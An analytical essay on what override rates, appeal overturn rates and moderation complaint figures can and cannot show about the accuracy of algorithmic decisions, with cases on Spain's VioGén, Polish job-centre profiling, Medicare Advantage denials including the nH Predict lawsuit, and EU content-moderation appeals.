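Takeovers still count if the driver was responding to a failure, but the company decides whether that was the case, so it keeps some of its old discretion. Companies must report a failure even if a simulation predicts that it would have done no harm. Reporting hard braking requires less judgement. For each event, the company must also state what kind of object the system had detected, and one of the options is "no recognized object", which would suggest a false alarm. Commenters on the draft had asked for the change partly to spare companies the work of reporting routine takeovers.

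### Spain's domestic-violence scores

Spanish police use the risk tool VioGén to help decide how much protection to give a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire with 35 risk indicators, and the software adds up the weighted answers and assigns one of five risk levels, from negligible to extreme. Officers can raise the level but can't lower it. According to Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), they leave it unchanged in 95% of cases.

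Eticas, which audits algorithms, concludes that officers are delegating the decision to the software. Juan José López-Ossorio, a psychologist who has helped run VioGén since its early stages, instead told ABC News that officers who are very experienced with the tool tend to trust its results, and that using it reduces the bias in professionals' own judgement.

Officers kept VioGén's risk level in 95% of cases, but this doesn't show how often the levels were right. If 95% of the levels were right and the rest were too low, officers who caught every error would keep 95% of them. They would also keep 95% if the levels were often wrong and they raised one in twenty more or less at random. The figure also leaves out cases where officers thought the level was too high, because they cannot lower it. Eticas at one point describes the figure as 95% of officers, but it is a share of cases, so it doesn't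 show whether every officer occasionally raises a level or a few raise many and the rest raise none.

The figure is also old. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces it to a 2014 study, and the police introduced a new version of the questionnaire in 2019. Yet a New York Times investigation, reprinted in The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), quotes officials giving about the same rate. Either they were repeating the old number, or officers overrode the scores about as often after the questionnaire changed. Workload may also affect the rate, since Eticas cites research suggesting that officers relied on the scores more when the pandemic gave them more to do.

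What happened to the women is better evidence of accuracy. According to interior ministry figures in the same investigation, about 8% of women at the negligible level and 14% at the low level reported further harm, so the tool at least ranked these two groups correctly. The investigation also found that 55 of the 98 victims (56%) in a judicial review of homicides had a negligible or low score. By Eticas's figures, these two levels made up between 87% and 94% of active cases from 2015 to 2021, so women at the higher levels seem to have died at roughly five to thirteen times the rate of the others. The comparison is rough, because the homicides may come from different years and extra protection may have saved some women at the higher levels. It suggests that the scores were informative, even though they missed most of the victims.

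These numbers don't measure whether officers' overrides helped. To find out, researchers would need to follow the women whose risk level an officer raised, but the ministry has seldom let academics use VioGén's data, according to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*. Ministry sources dismissed the Eticas audit because it rested on 31 interviews, according to an elDiario.es article in the AI Incident Database. That is a fair criticism of the audit's conclusions about women's experiences, but the 95% figure didn't come from the interviews. The government announced a major overhaul of the system in January 2025 (The Star, *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism*, 2025), so the older figures may no longer describe how officers use it.

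### Poland's profiles of unemployed people

From 2014 to 2019, job centres in Poland used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the services they could get. The software scored the answers to 24 questions and recommended a profile, and a caseworker made the final choice. Staff disliked the software, but caseworkers changed fewer than 4% of its recommendations.

The override rate was low, but Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) found that the algorithm failed basic methodological standards. The data on unemployed people were unreliable, and the developers had fitted the formula to prior assumptions. The labour ministry adjusted the formula to put 60% of people in profile II and 20% in each of the other two. In 2015 it changed the targets to 70% in profile II and 15% in each of the others. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article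 by the legal scholar Jędrzej Niklas, gives the actual shares as 2% in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III, which differ noticeably from both targets.

The 2015 change gives a lower bound on the errors. The ministry estimated that it would affect the profiles of more than 10% of unemployed people. If each person had one right profile, then either the old version or the new one was wrong about everyone whose profile changed. The two versions' error rates must therefore add up to more than 10%, so at least one version was wrong about more than 5% of people. Even if all the caseworkers' changes were corrections, they could not have caught all of those errors.

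Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, used interviews, documents and statistics to find out why caseworkers who criticised the algorithm so rarely overrode it. They point to policy and to how job centres were run, such as the rule that caseworkers had to give a reason only if they departed from the recommendation. Some caseworkers also worked around the tool by choosing answers that would produce the profile they wanted, which the log records as agreement. Niklas reports that many clerks treated the computer as the decision-maker, others used the profile as one part of a wider assessment, and some fitted it to what the unemployed person wanted.

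### Acceptance rates for code suggestions

AI coding assistants, which propose the next few lines of a program, have a similar measure called the acceptance rate, the number of suggestions the programmer accepts divided by the number shown. If ignoring a suggestion counts as rejecting it, an acceptance rate of 30% is an override rate of 70%. Programmers may ignore correct suggestions because they have another approach in mind, so this doesn't mean that 70% of the suggestions were wrong. Acceptance is also weak evidence of correctness, because programmers often accept code before they run it and may rewrite it a minute later.

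A developer can also raise the acceptance rate by showing fewer suggestions. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 suggestions and programmers accept 300. The developer then hides the 500 that seem least likely to be accepted, of which programmers would have accepted 50. The acceptance rate rises from 30% to 50%, although the model is the same and programmers have lost 50 suggestions they would have used. The change might still help programmers, because useless suggestions are distracting. To find out whether the code was good, the developer would have to check how much of it passed its tests and was still in the program weeks later.

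### Override rates as evidence of oversight

Some laws treat a decision differently if a person takes a real part in it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they have legal or similarly serious effects. In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 classes a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to disregard or override the output and to stay aware of automation bias. None of these provisions sets a minimum override rate.

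Critics and regulators can still treat a very low override rate as a reason to investigate. Spanish law requires arrangements for supervising and auditing fully automated administrative decisions, but VioGén formally leaves the decision to an officer. Eticas argues that independent audits should be compulsory for such a system anyway, because officers leave 95% of its scores unchanged. That is a good reason for an audit, but it doesn't prove that officers accept the scores without thinking.

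Whether reviewers can oversee a model depends largely on their working conditions. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) recommends operators with the right expertise, training and support, as well as explainable decisions and a clear interface. *How Context Matters*, a 2025 study of the Polish profiling system, found that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all affected how caseworkers supervised it. An inspector can check these conditions directly. A more demanding check is to plant known errors among the recommendations and count how many the reviewers catch, provided that something stops the planted errors from taking effect. A required override rate would be much easier to satisfy, because reviewers who had to change 5% of decisions could change borderline cases.

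### When the rate becomes a target

A manager can reduce overrides without improving the model, either by telling staff to stay close to its recommendations or by making disagreement more work than agreement. The Polish system added work by asking for reasons, and Allegheny County did so by requiring a supervisor's approval to screen out some cases. Such rules may stop staff from overruling sound advice on a whim, but they can also discourage overrides that staff ought to make.

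Suppose a model is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and staff override 80% of its wrong outputs and 5% of its right ones. The override rate is 12.5%. The organisation then makes staff fill in a long form for every override, and they override only 40% of the wrong outputs and 2% of the right ones. Staff now let through 60 errors instead of 20, but the override rate has dropped to 5.8%, which looks like a big improvement.

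Removing the alerts that people override most often lowers the override rate. A hospital that went by the override rates in Nanji and colleagues' outpatient study would remove the age and kidney alerts before the allergy alerts, even though, of the three, only the allergy alerts were usually right to dismiss. Hospitals need to cut useless alerts, but they have to review the overrides to know which alerts are useless.

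### Testing overrides by their outcomes

A better test is whether overriding the model improved decisions. Comparing outcomes after overrides with outcomes after agreement can mislead, because people may override a model mostly in the harder cases. It is fairer to compare the professionals with the model on the same cases. In Yi and colleagues' study of eardrum images, clinicians rejected the model's prediction in 104 readings. The clinicians were right in 33 of these, while the published counts imply that the model was right in between 55 and 71. The clinicians would have been right more often overall if they had accepted all 104 predictions.

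That calculation was possible because experts had already established the diagnoses. Outside a study, an override may change the outcome that would have shown whether it was right. Suppose VioGén rates 1,000 women as low risk and officers raise the rating for 50 of them. Without extra protection, 28% of those 50 would suffer further violence, compared with 14% of the rest, so the officers have chosen well. If the higher rating brings protection that halves the risk for those 50, 14% of each group suffer further violence, and the officers seem to have chosen at random.

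Sometimes an override prevents the outcome from being observed, as when a judge detains a defendant against a risk tool's recommendation to release. Researchers can partly solve this selective-labels problem where courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. Strict and lenient judges then see similar defendants, so researchers can use the behavior of those released by lenient judges to roughly estimate how those detained by strict judges would have behaved.

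Researchers can compare a judge with the tool at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them fail to appear in court. If releasing the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have led to an estimated 12 failures, the judge's departures from the tool made things worse by this measure. If it would have led to 20, the judge probably had information that the tool lacked. The estimate is weakest for defendants whom even lenient judges detain, because there are hardly any outcomes to observe for people like them. The comparison also covers only one of a judge's aims. A judge may accept a higher risk of a missed hearing so that a parent can stay at home with a child.

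Overrides can help in one direction and fail in the other, as the Allegheny County call workers' overrides did. An average result can hide this, so an outcome test should treat the two directions separately.

### Keeping the rate as one indicator

The override rate is still worth recording because it takes almost no effort to collect, covers every recommendation and is available long before most outcomes are. It is probably most useful for deciding where to investigate. If caseworkers in one job centre change 10% of profiles and those in another, with similar clients, change none, somebody should find out why, even if nobody knows what the right rate would be.

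An override rate is more informative alongside measures that fail in different ways. A random audit of accepted and overridden recommendations can show how often each was wrong, and a record of edited answers can show whether staff are getting round a tool without overriding it. California's new rules apply the same idea to self-driving cars. A company that reports few system failures but a lot of hard braking with no recognised object would need to explain the discrepancy.

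## What the outcomes of appeals measure: insurance denials

The overturn rate covers only contested decisions, so it would equal the error rate for all decisions only if the contested ones were typical. They usually aren't, because people have more reason to appeal when they think they can win.

American health insurance has some of the best public data on this problem. Medicare, the federal health programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, lets them get cover from a private insurer through Medicare Advantage, which had 33 million members in 2024. These insurers usually require doctors to get their approval before providing costly services such as hospital stays and chemotherapy, a process called prior authorisation. Some insurers use AI to review the requests, but the public statistics don't separate decisions made with AI from those made without it.

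### What the 2024 figures leave open

The health-policy research organisation KFF compiles the figures that insurers have to report. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers decided 52.8 million requests that year and denied 4.1 million of them (7.7%) in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least partly. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all denials that insurers reversed:

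share of denials reversed = appeal rate × overturn rate = 11.5% × 80.7% = 9.3%

Out of every 1,000 denials, patients appealed 115, of which insurers reversed 93 and upheld 22. Nobody contested the other 885. Suppose that every reversed denial was wrong and every upheld one was right. The number of wrongful denials is then 93 plus however many of the 885 were wrong, which appeal data can't show. The wrongful share therefore lies somewhere between 9.3% and 97.8%. It would be 80.7% if the uncontested denials were wrong as often as the contested ones, and 13.7% if only 5% of the uncontested denials were wrong.

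The width of this range always equals the share of denials that nobody appealed. The table gives the same calculation for one insurer, Kaiser, and for two services in traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself.

| | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Denials reversed | Possible wrongful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 9.3% to 97.8% |
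| Kaiser's Medicare Advantage plans, 2024 | 1.6% | 51.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% to 99.2% |
| Traditional Medicare, medical equipment, 2022 | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1.0% | 1.0% to 99.5% |
| Traditional Medicare, ambulance transport, 2022 | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5.2% | 5.2% to 85.6% |

Decisions on medical equipment had a much higher overturn rate than those on ambulances, but the share of all denials that were reversed was higher for ambulances. Neither comparison shows which kind of denial was wrong more often.

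Trends are also hard to interpret. Patients appealed only 7.5% of Medicare Advantage denials in 2019, and insurers overturned more than 80% of appealed denials every year from 2019 to 2024. The share of all denials that they overturned rose from about 6% to 9.3% because more people appealed, so the increase is not evidence that the original decisions got worse. These figures also leave out the 48.7 million requests that insurers approved in full in 2024, some of which they may have approved by mistake.

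### A random audit of denials

Only a review of uncontested denials can narrow the range. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), from the US Department of Health and Human Services Office of Inspector General, reports one such review. The office drew a random sample of 250 denials issued by 15 of the largest insurers in the first week of June 2019, and excluded three as ineligible. Experts in Medicare's coverage rules read the files. If a case depended on medical need, a doctor read it too, and the service counted as necessary only if a panel of three doctors agreed.

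The audit estimated that 13.3% of the denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.9% to 19.3%. In the same year, more than 80% of appeals succeeded. Using that success rate to estimate the share of all denials that were wrong would have given a figure about six times too high. Insurers reversed about 6% of all denials, which is less than half the audit's estimate.

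The two sources differ in the insurers and period they cover and in the standard used to judge a denial. KFF's figures cover all Medicare Advantage insurers for a full year, while the audit covers one week at companies with nearly 80% of the members. The auditors checked whether traditional Medicare would have covered the service, whereas an insurer deciding an appeal considers whether to approve the request now, perhaps with new documents and under its own clinical criteria. The inspector general also couldn't tell whether some of the denials in the 13.3% had broken any rule, because insurers could add their own criteria and the official guidance on which ones they could add was vague. A later rule required plans to follow the same coverage criteria as traditional Medicare from 2024, so the wrongful share that year could be quite different from 13%.

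The audit also found that within three months, insurers had reversed about a fifth of the wrongful denials (2.8% of all denials), mostly after appeals. In the sample, insurers reversed every wrongful denial that a patient or doctor had appealed. The appeals process apparently worked well when it was used, but most wrongful denials were never appealed.

A second sample covered refusals to pay for care that providers had already delivered. An estimated 18.1% of those refusals were wrongful, and insurers had reversed about 35% of the wrongful ones within three months. Providers may contest more errors than patients do because they have billing staff and keep records. Some won by sending a screenshot of the insurer's own approval. However, both estimates have wide margins of error, so the difference could be due to chance.

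### Nursing-facility denials

HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, published in June 2026, covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, where patients get nursing care and therapy after a hospital stay. Its figures are for June 2024 and come from 19 insurers, which had about 86% of all Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed (2026). The insurers denied 12% of requests. Patients and providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers overturned 95% of the appealed denials.

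naviHealth, a contractor owned by the insurer UnitedHealth Group, handled half of the requests. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% when insurers handled requests themselves and 9% at other contractors. When patients appealed naviHealth's denials, insurers overturned 97%. Becker's reported in *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* that UnitedHealth overturned 99.7% of its own appealed denials.

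The inspector general concludes that some patients were initially refused care they needed, and that the rate raises concerns about the denials nobody appealed. This is more careful than saying 95% of the denials were wrong. Insurers reversed about 17% of all nursing-facility denials, so by the same reasoning as before, the wrongful share could be anywhere from 17% to 99%.

An overturn rate close to 100% also makes each reversal less informative. It could mean that nearly everyone who appealed had a strong case, or that the insurer reverses almost any denial a patient contests, whether or not the denial was correct. In the second case, winning an appeal is little evidence that the denial was a mistake.

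The inspector general's companion report, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covered the same insurers and month but found that they overturned only 36% of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation, even though they denied these requests far more often. According to Becker's, UnitedHealth denied 71% of requests for long-term care hospitals and 66% for rehabilitation. Overturn rates for rehabilitation ranged from 14% at one insurer to 86% at another. The denials may have been sounder in these cases, or reviewers may have been less willing to change them. Since the insurer itself decides the first appeal, a low overturn rate isn't independent evidence that its original decisions were right.

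### The "90% error rate" of nH Predict

naviHealth developed a tool called nH Predict, which compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with records of six million earlier patients. From these it predicts how much care the patient will need and when they can go home. In November 2023 the estates of two patients sued UnitedHealth over the tool. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that the company used it in place of doctors' judgement while knowing that it had a "90% error rate".

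The complaint alleges an overturn rate of more than 90%, counting denials that "are reversed" through the company's internal appeals or by federal administrative law judges. It says this "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something that plaintiffs believe but can't yet prove. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) adds that more than 80% of appeals against prior-authorisation denials succeed, which is close to the figure for all Medicare Advantage insurers. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* (Potter, 2026) points out that the widely quoted 90% covers only denials that patients challenged.

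The complaints also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If this and the 90% figure were both right, patients would contest two of every 1,000 denials and win both or nearly both, and the other 998 would go unexamined. The 90% figure is weaker evidence about the tool when fewer patients appeal. The 0.2% figure is doubtful here because the complaints take it from a study of Marketplace plans, which people buy for themselves under the Affordable Care Act. Appeals are much more common in Medicare Advantage.

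The overturn rate can also miss errors that patients did contest. Gene Lokken, whose estate is the lead plaintiff, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. The insurer stopped covering his nursing care after less than three weeks and, according to the complaint, rejected his appeal. His case would therefore count as a correct denial in the overturn rate, although his family believes the denial was wrong.

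To calculate an error rate for nH Predict itself, researchers would have to decide how many days a prediction can be off before it counts as wrong, then find out how long each patient needed care. Appeals would give them a biased sample, since a patient has no reason to contest a prediction that was too generous. Comparing predictions with actual stays might not work either. The plaintiffs allege that the company told staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length. If so, the predictions would look accurate partly because staff adjusted the stays to match them.

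In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group denies the 90% claim and argues that the figure appears to rest on data for the whole market. Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, told Becker's that the tool is a guide to the help a patient may need and that staff do not use it to decide coverage (*Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). In its *Answer to Amended Complaint* (2025), Humana, another insurer that patients sued over nH Predict, also denies using the tool to refuse coverage. If the companies are right, even an accurate overturn rate would measure decisions that the tool didn't make.

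The inspector general's 97% figure confirms that naviHealth's nursing-facility denials were rarely upheld on appeal. It does not settle the dispute, because it is another overturn rate and covers the contractor's admission decisions whether or not the tool influenced them.

In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the lawsuit but let two claims continue, for breach of contract and breach of the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing (InsuranceNewsNet, *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*). In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents, granting the plaintiffs' requests at least partly in six of seven categories (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) then let the company add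 a defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October 2026 to disclose their experts. As of September 2026 the court had not certified the case as a class action.

### Why insurers reverse denials

An insurer may reverse a denial for several reasons, only some of which involve a mistake by a model. One common explanation is that the doctor's office sent documents that were missing from the original request. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, made this objection to the inspector general's 2026 reports, which give no reasons for the denials or reversals (Connole (2026), in *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency*). KFF gives the same warning about its own figures.

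The 2019 data give AHIP's argument some support. Insurers reversed about 6% of that year's denials on appeal, but auditors estimated that only 2.8% of denials were both wrong and reversed within three months. If the two figures describe similar populations, the auditors would not have counted about half of the reversed denials as wrong. This estimate is rough because the confidence interval for the 2.8% runs from 1.4% to 5.7% and some reversals may have taken longer than three months.

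However, a denial that is overturned after new documents arrive may still have been wrong when it was made. In one case from the audit, an insurer refused a scan for a patient with endometrial cancer and approved it five weeks later, after the provider appealed and sent more information. The doctors on the audit's panel found that the original request had contained enough information. Another insurer refused a drug because it wanted records of the patient's earlier treatment, which were already in its files.

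Some reversals expose a fault in the insurer's rules. One patient still had hand pain and weakness five months after a fall, and the insurer refused an MRI because its criteria required an X-ray first. Medicare had no such requirement, and the audit's doctors noted that an X-ray can miss injuries to muscles and ligaments. The insurer reversed the denial on appeal. A model that applied the insurer's criteria perfectly would also have refused the MRI, so the remedy would be to change the criteria.

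An insurer may also give in because defending a denial would cost more than the care. The MRI scans in the audit cost roughly $300 to $365 each. If defending a denial took $400 of staff time, the insurer would save money by approving the scan, even if it was sure to win the appeal. This is a weaker explanation for the 95% overturn rate on nursing-facility denials, since traditional Medicare paid an average of $11,592 per stay in 2018. Still, an insurer that conceded all of those appeals would avoid paying for the 82% of denied requests that nobody appealed, unless patients or doctors requested the care again.

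If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial on appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Marketplace plans and managed care under Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, have no automatic outside medical review. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that in 2025 the largest insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid and 43% in Marketplace plans. The inspector general has suggested that automatic review encourages Medicare Advantage insurers to look more closely at the first appeal, which could explain part of the gap. The 67% can't be compared directly with the 80.7% for 2024, because the 2025 figure covers only non-urgent requests at six insurers.

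Finally, a person or an ordinary computer system may have made the original mistake. In one payment case, a reviewer didn't realise that a nursing facility belonged to the insurer's network. In another, a badly programmed claims system picked the wrong tax number for a physiotherapy provider, and the insurer said the same fault might have affected 163 other payment requests. One contested case can therefore reveal many identical errors only if somebody looks for the cause.

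Miranda Yaver, a health-policy researcher whom Connole interviewed, proposes requiring insurers to explain each reversal. The explanations would show whether the denial was wrong from the start or whether a billing code or the patient's condition had since changed. To trace errors to a model, an insurer would also have to record the model's recommendation, whether a person changed it and which documents were available at the time.

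### Who appeals

The economist Steven Shavell gave the classic argument for trusting appeals as a way to find errors in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995). People who lose a case often know whether the decision was mistaken. If reviewers reverse mistaken decisions more often than correct ones, an appeal is worth more to someone who was wronged. A person who cares only about the expected gain will appeal when

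chance of reversal × value of winning > cost of appealing

Suppose a treatment is worth $5,000 to a patient, and reviewers reverse 90% of wrongful denials and 20% of correct ones. An appeal is then worth $4,500 on average to a wrongly denied patient and $1,000 to a correctly denied one. If appealing costs $2,000 in time and trouble, every wrongly denied patient appeals and nobody else does. The reviewers can then find errors without re-examining every decision.

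In this ideal case, the appeal rate equals the wrongful share of denials. The overturn rate measures only how reliably reviewers recognise wrongful denials, so it is 90% whether there are ten of them or ten thousand. By this argument, 11.5% of Medicare Advantage denials in 2024 would have been wrongful. That happens to be close to the audit's 13.3% for 2019, but the audit also shows that appeals weren't working as Shavell's argument requires.

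By a rough calculation from the 2019 figures, about 133 of every 1,000 denials were wrongful by the audit's standard, and insurers soon reversed about 28 of those. Patients and doctors appealed 75 denials. If the 28 reversals all followed appeals, the other 47 appeals were against correct denials, so people appealed about 21% of the wrongful denials and 5% of the correct ones. That makes them about four times as likely to appeal a wrongful denial, but the uncertainty in the 2.8% estimate alone means the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 20. Shavell seems to be right that wronged people appeal more often, but most of them still didn't appeal. Many patients have never read the coverage rules and can't tell whether a denial broke them, and illness and a lack of help also affect who appeals.

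Differences in appeal rates give Shavell's argument mixed support. If only people with strong cases bother to appeal, services and insurers with low appeal rates should have high overturn rates. Medical equipment and ambulance transport in traditional Medicare fit this pattern, but Kaiser doesn't. Its members appealed the smallest share of denials of any Medicare Advantage insurer and also won least often. The appeal rate also rose by half from 2019 to 2024, which should have brought in weaker cases, but the overturn rate stayed above 80%. Insurers' policies on when to concede probably affect the overturn rate at least as much as the strength of the cases.

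George Priest and Benjamin Klein made a different prediction in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), a paper on why some lawsuits go to trial while most settle. When both sides can see who would win, they save money by settling. They go to trial when they disagree about the likely result, which happens mostly in close cases. In the simplest version of the model, where both sides have the same amount at stake and predict the result fairly accurately, plaintiffs win about half of all trials. The win rate stays near 50% even if the law becomes much stricter or defendants behave much worse, because the parties settle the newly obvious cases.

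Overturn rates of 80.7% and 95% are far above 50%, probably mainly because patients have little chance to settle before appealing. When an insurer sees an obvious error and gives in, Priest and Klein would call this a settlement, but it appears in the Medicare statistics as a successful appeal. The stakes are also unequal, since a patient may lose weeks of care while the insurer risks the cost of one claim.

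The averages for Medicaid (47%), Marketplace plans (43%) and inpatient rehabilitation (43%) are closer to the prediction. But individual insurers' rates ranged from 22% to 81% in Medicaid and from 16% to 54% in Marketplace plans, so the averages are weak evidence that close cases explain the results.

Priest and Klein's more general point still applies, because the overturn rate depends on which disputes reach a formal appeal. Suppose an insurer starts correcting obvious mistakes as soon as a doctor calls. Patients get their treatment sooner, but the strongest cases no longer become appeals, so the overturn rate falls. It would also fall if the insurer rejected more of the appeals it received.

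## Appeals and user reports in content moderation

Social networks receive objections to both kinds of moderation error. Authors can appeal when the platform wrongly removes their posts. When it wrongly leaves a post up, the author has no reason to object, but other users can see the post and report it. Appeals by authors are therefore evidence about a moderation system's precision, and reports that the platform confirms are evidence about its recall. Insurance appeals, by contrast, provide almost no evidence about wrongful approvals, because the patients who benefit from them have no reason to object.

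### The two routes under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, gives both authors and people who report content a right to challenge the platform's decision. Under the text published by the Council of the EU, when software removes a post, the platform must tell the author which rule the post broke and how to contest the decision. The author then has at least six months to complain for free through the platform's internal system. Software can help with the review, but qualified staff must supervise the review. An author who is still dissatisfied can take the case to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator. These bodies normally have 90 days to decide, and their decisions don't bind the platform. The author can also go to court at any stage.

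The route for content left up starts later, after someone finds and reports the post, because a platform doesn't notify anyone when its software leaves a post up. If the platform declines to act on the report, the person who made it can use the same internal complaint system and outside bodies.

*From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) collects the figures from Instagram's first four reports under the Act. Users sent about 1.23 million notices of allegedly illegal content, and Instagram removed content in response about 307,000 times, or once for every four notices. In each case, the content had stayed online until a person reported it. Not all of these were software failures, since a program can hardly detect that a claim about a private individual is false. The notices that didn't lead to removal may have been mistaken, or Instagram may have been wrong to reject them.

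Few people complain when a platform rejects their report. In the first half of 2025, YouTube received 483,750 complaints about action it had taken and 5,782 about reports it had not acted on, a ratio of 84 to 1 (Google, *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report*, 2025). People who lose a video or an income have much more reason to complain than people who only saw a bad video. YouTube's internal complaints therefore contain far more information about wrongful restrictions than about missed violations.

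### 165 million contested decisions

According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026), users had contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal systems by February 2026, and platforms had reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. Outside dispute-settlement bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they closed.

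Neither percentage is an error rate for moderation as a whole. The reversals would be 1% of all decisions if platforms made 5 billion over the period, and 5% if they made 1 billion. As with insurance denials, the uncontested decisions could contain many more errors or hardly any. The 52% comes from a tiny group of people who had heard of the outside bodies and thought a non-binding decision was worth pursuing. Both figures also omit violating posts that nobody reported.

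In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions to enforce their own terms, not in response to reports of illegal content. A reversal therefore usually means that the platform misapplied its own rules, but it doesn't show whether those rules were good.

Google's figures for the first half of 2025 suggest that the 30% is an average over very different kinds of decisions. The table leaves out complaints that ended without a decision, for example because the user withdrew them.

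| Google service | Decisions upheld | Decisions reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 489,655 | 1,326,259 | 73% |
| Maps | 814,957 | 1,301,179 | 61% |
| YouTube | 193,764 | 247,357 | 56% |
| Ads on YouTube | 1,093,121 | 619,437 | 36% |
| Account closures and some advertising complaints | 525,731 | 40,727 | 7% |

The Shopping figures cover product listings and advertisements, which few people think of as content moderation. According to Google, most of YouTube's reversals lifted restrictions on earning money from a video, which it regards as an expected result of rules that protect advertisers. The YouTube figure is therefore not the share of contested video removals that were wrong. As with insurance, some reversals also follow new information from the person who complained.

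Calculating an appeal rate requires a reliable count of all moderation decisions, but the public counts conflict. Platforms must send a record of each restriction to a public database and also publish totals in their own reports. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the two for the second half of 2025. YouTube reported taking 29.95 million actions on its own initiative against users' content for breaking its terms, but the database contained only about 170,000. If YouTube received as many complaints as in the previous half-year, the first count would give an appeal rate of about 1.6% and the second an impossible 285%. Sekwenz and colleagues found a gap within Instagram's first report, where the removals listed by category fell 71 million short of the stated total of 76 million.

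Appeals can still show that something has changed. Davy gives an example from Meta in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*. In late 2024, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in a quarter, to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number that succeeded more than doubled. Davy infers that Meta was probably blocking more innocent content. That seems right, although a more lenient appeals team would have produced the same pattern.

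### Appeals Centre Europe and its default decisions

Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified outside bodies, publishes enough detail to show how much an overturn rate depends on which cases it includes. Its *Transparency Report* covers April 2025 to March 2026, when the centre received more than 24,000 disputes about six platforms, of which about 12,400 were eligible. The centre asks the platform for the disputed content and judges whether the decision followed the platform's own policies. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the centre can issue a default decision in the user's favour without judging the merits.

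The centre examined the content in 2,907 cases and disagreed with the platform in 1,714 of them, or 59%. It issued default decisions in another 7,378 cases. The apparent error rate depends almost entirely on how an analyst treats these defaults.

| Treatment of the default decisions | Cases counted | Platform wrong | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 2,907 | 1,714 | 59% |
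| Count every default as a platform error | 10,285 | 9,092 | 88% |
| Count every default as a correct decision | 10,285 | 1,714 | 17% |

The 88% describes how often users won, but it includes defaults, which show only that the platform failed to supply the content. The centre's 59% is better because it leaves defaults out, but it isn't typical of all the disputes, because the examined cases clearly differed from the rest. Account suspensions made up 44% of eligible disputes, but the centre examined fewer than 150 of them because platforms so rarely supplied the content. It overturned 35% of those, compared with 52% of removals and 63% of decisions to leave content up.

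About 1,100 of the defaults concerned content left up, about 1,200 concerned removed content, and nearly all the others were suspensions. If the platforms were wrong in each group of defaults as often as in the examined cases of the same kind, they were wrong in about 47% of all cases. This rough correction assumes that the cases platforms supplied were typical of their kind. A platform that withheld the content whenever its decision looked weak would seem more accurate than it was.

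If content is still up, the centre can often examine it without the platform's help, because the user can send a link. A removed post or a suspended account is no longer public, so only the platform can supply the evidence. This is probably one reason about three-quarters of the examined cases concerned content left up, the reverse of the pattern in YouTube's internal complaints.

Platforms give various reasons for not supplying content. Appeals Centre Europe reports that some say they can't find it, and some argue that suspensions for repeated violations fall outside the Act. A YouTube spokesperson said the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing users' data, according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*. YouTube and the centre have since made a data-sharing agreement. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*,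 Eder, Russo and colleagues looked at 2025 data from several dispute bodies and also found that platforms' participation and information-sharing limited what the system could do. Some of them work for User Rights, another dispute body, so they have an interest in the matter.

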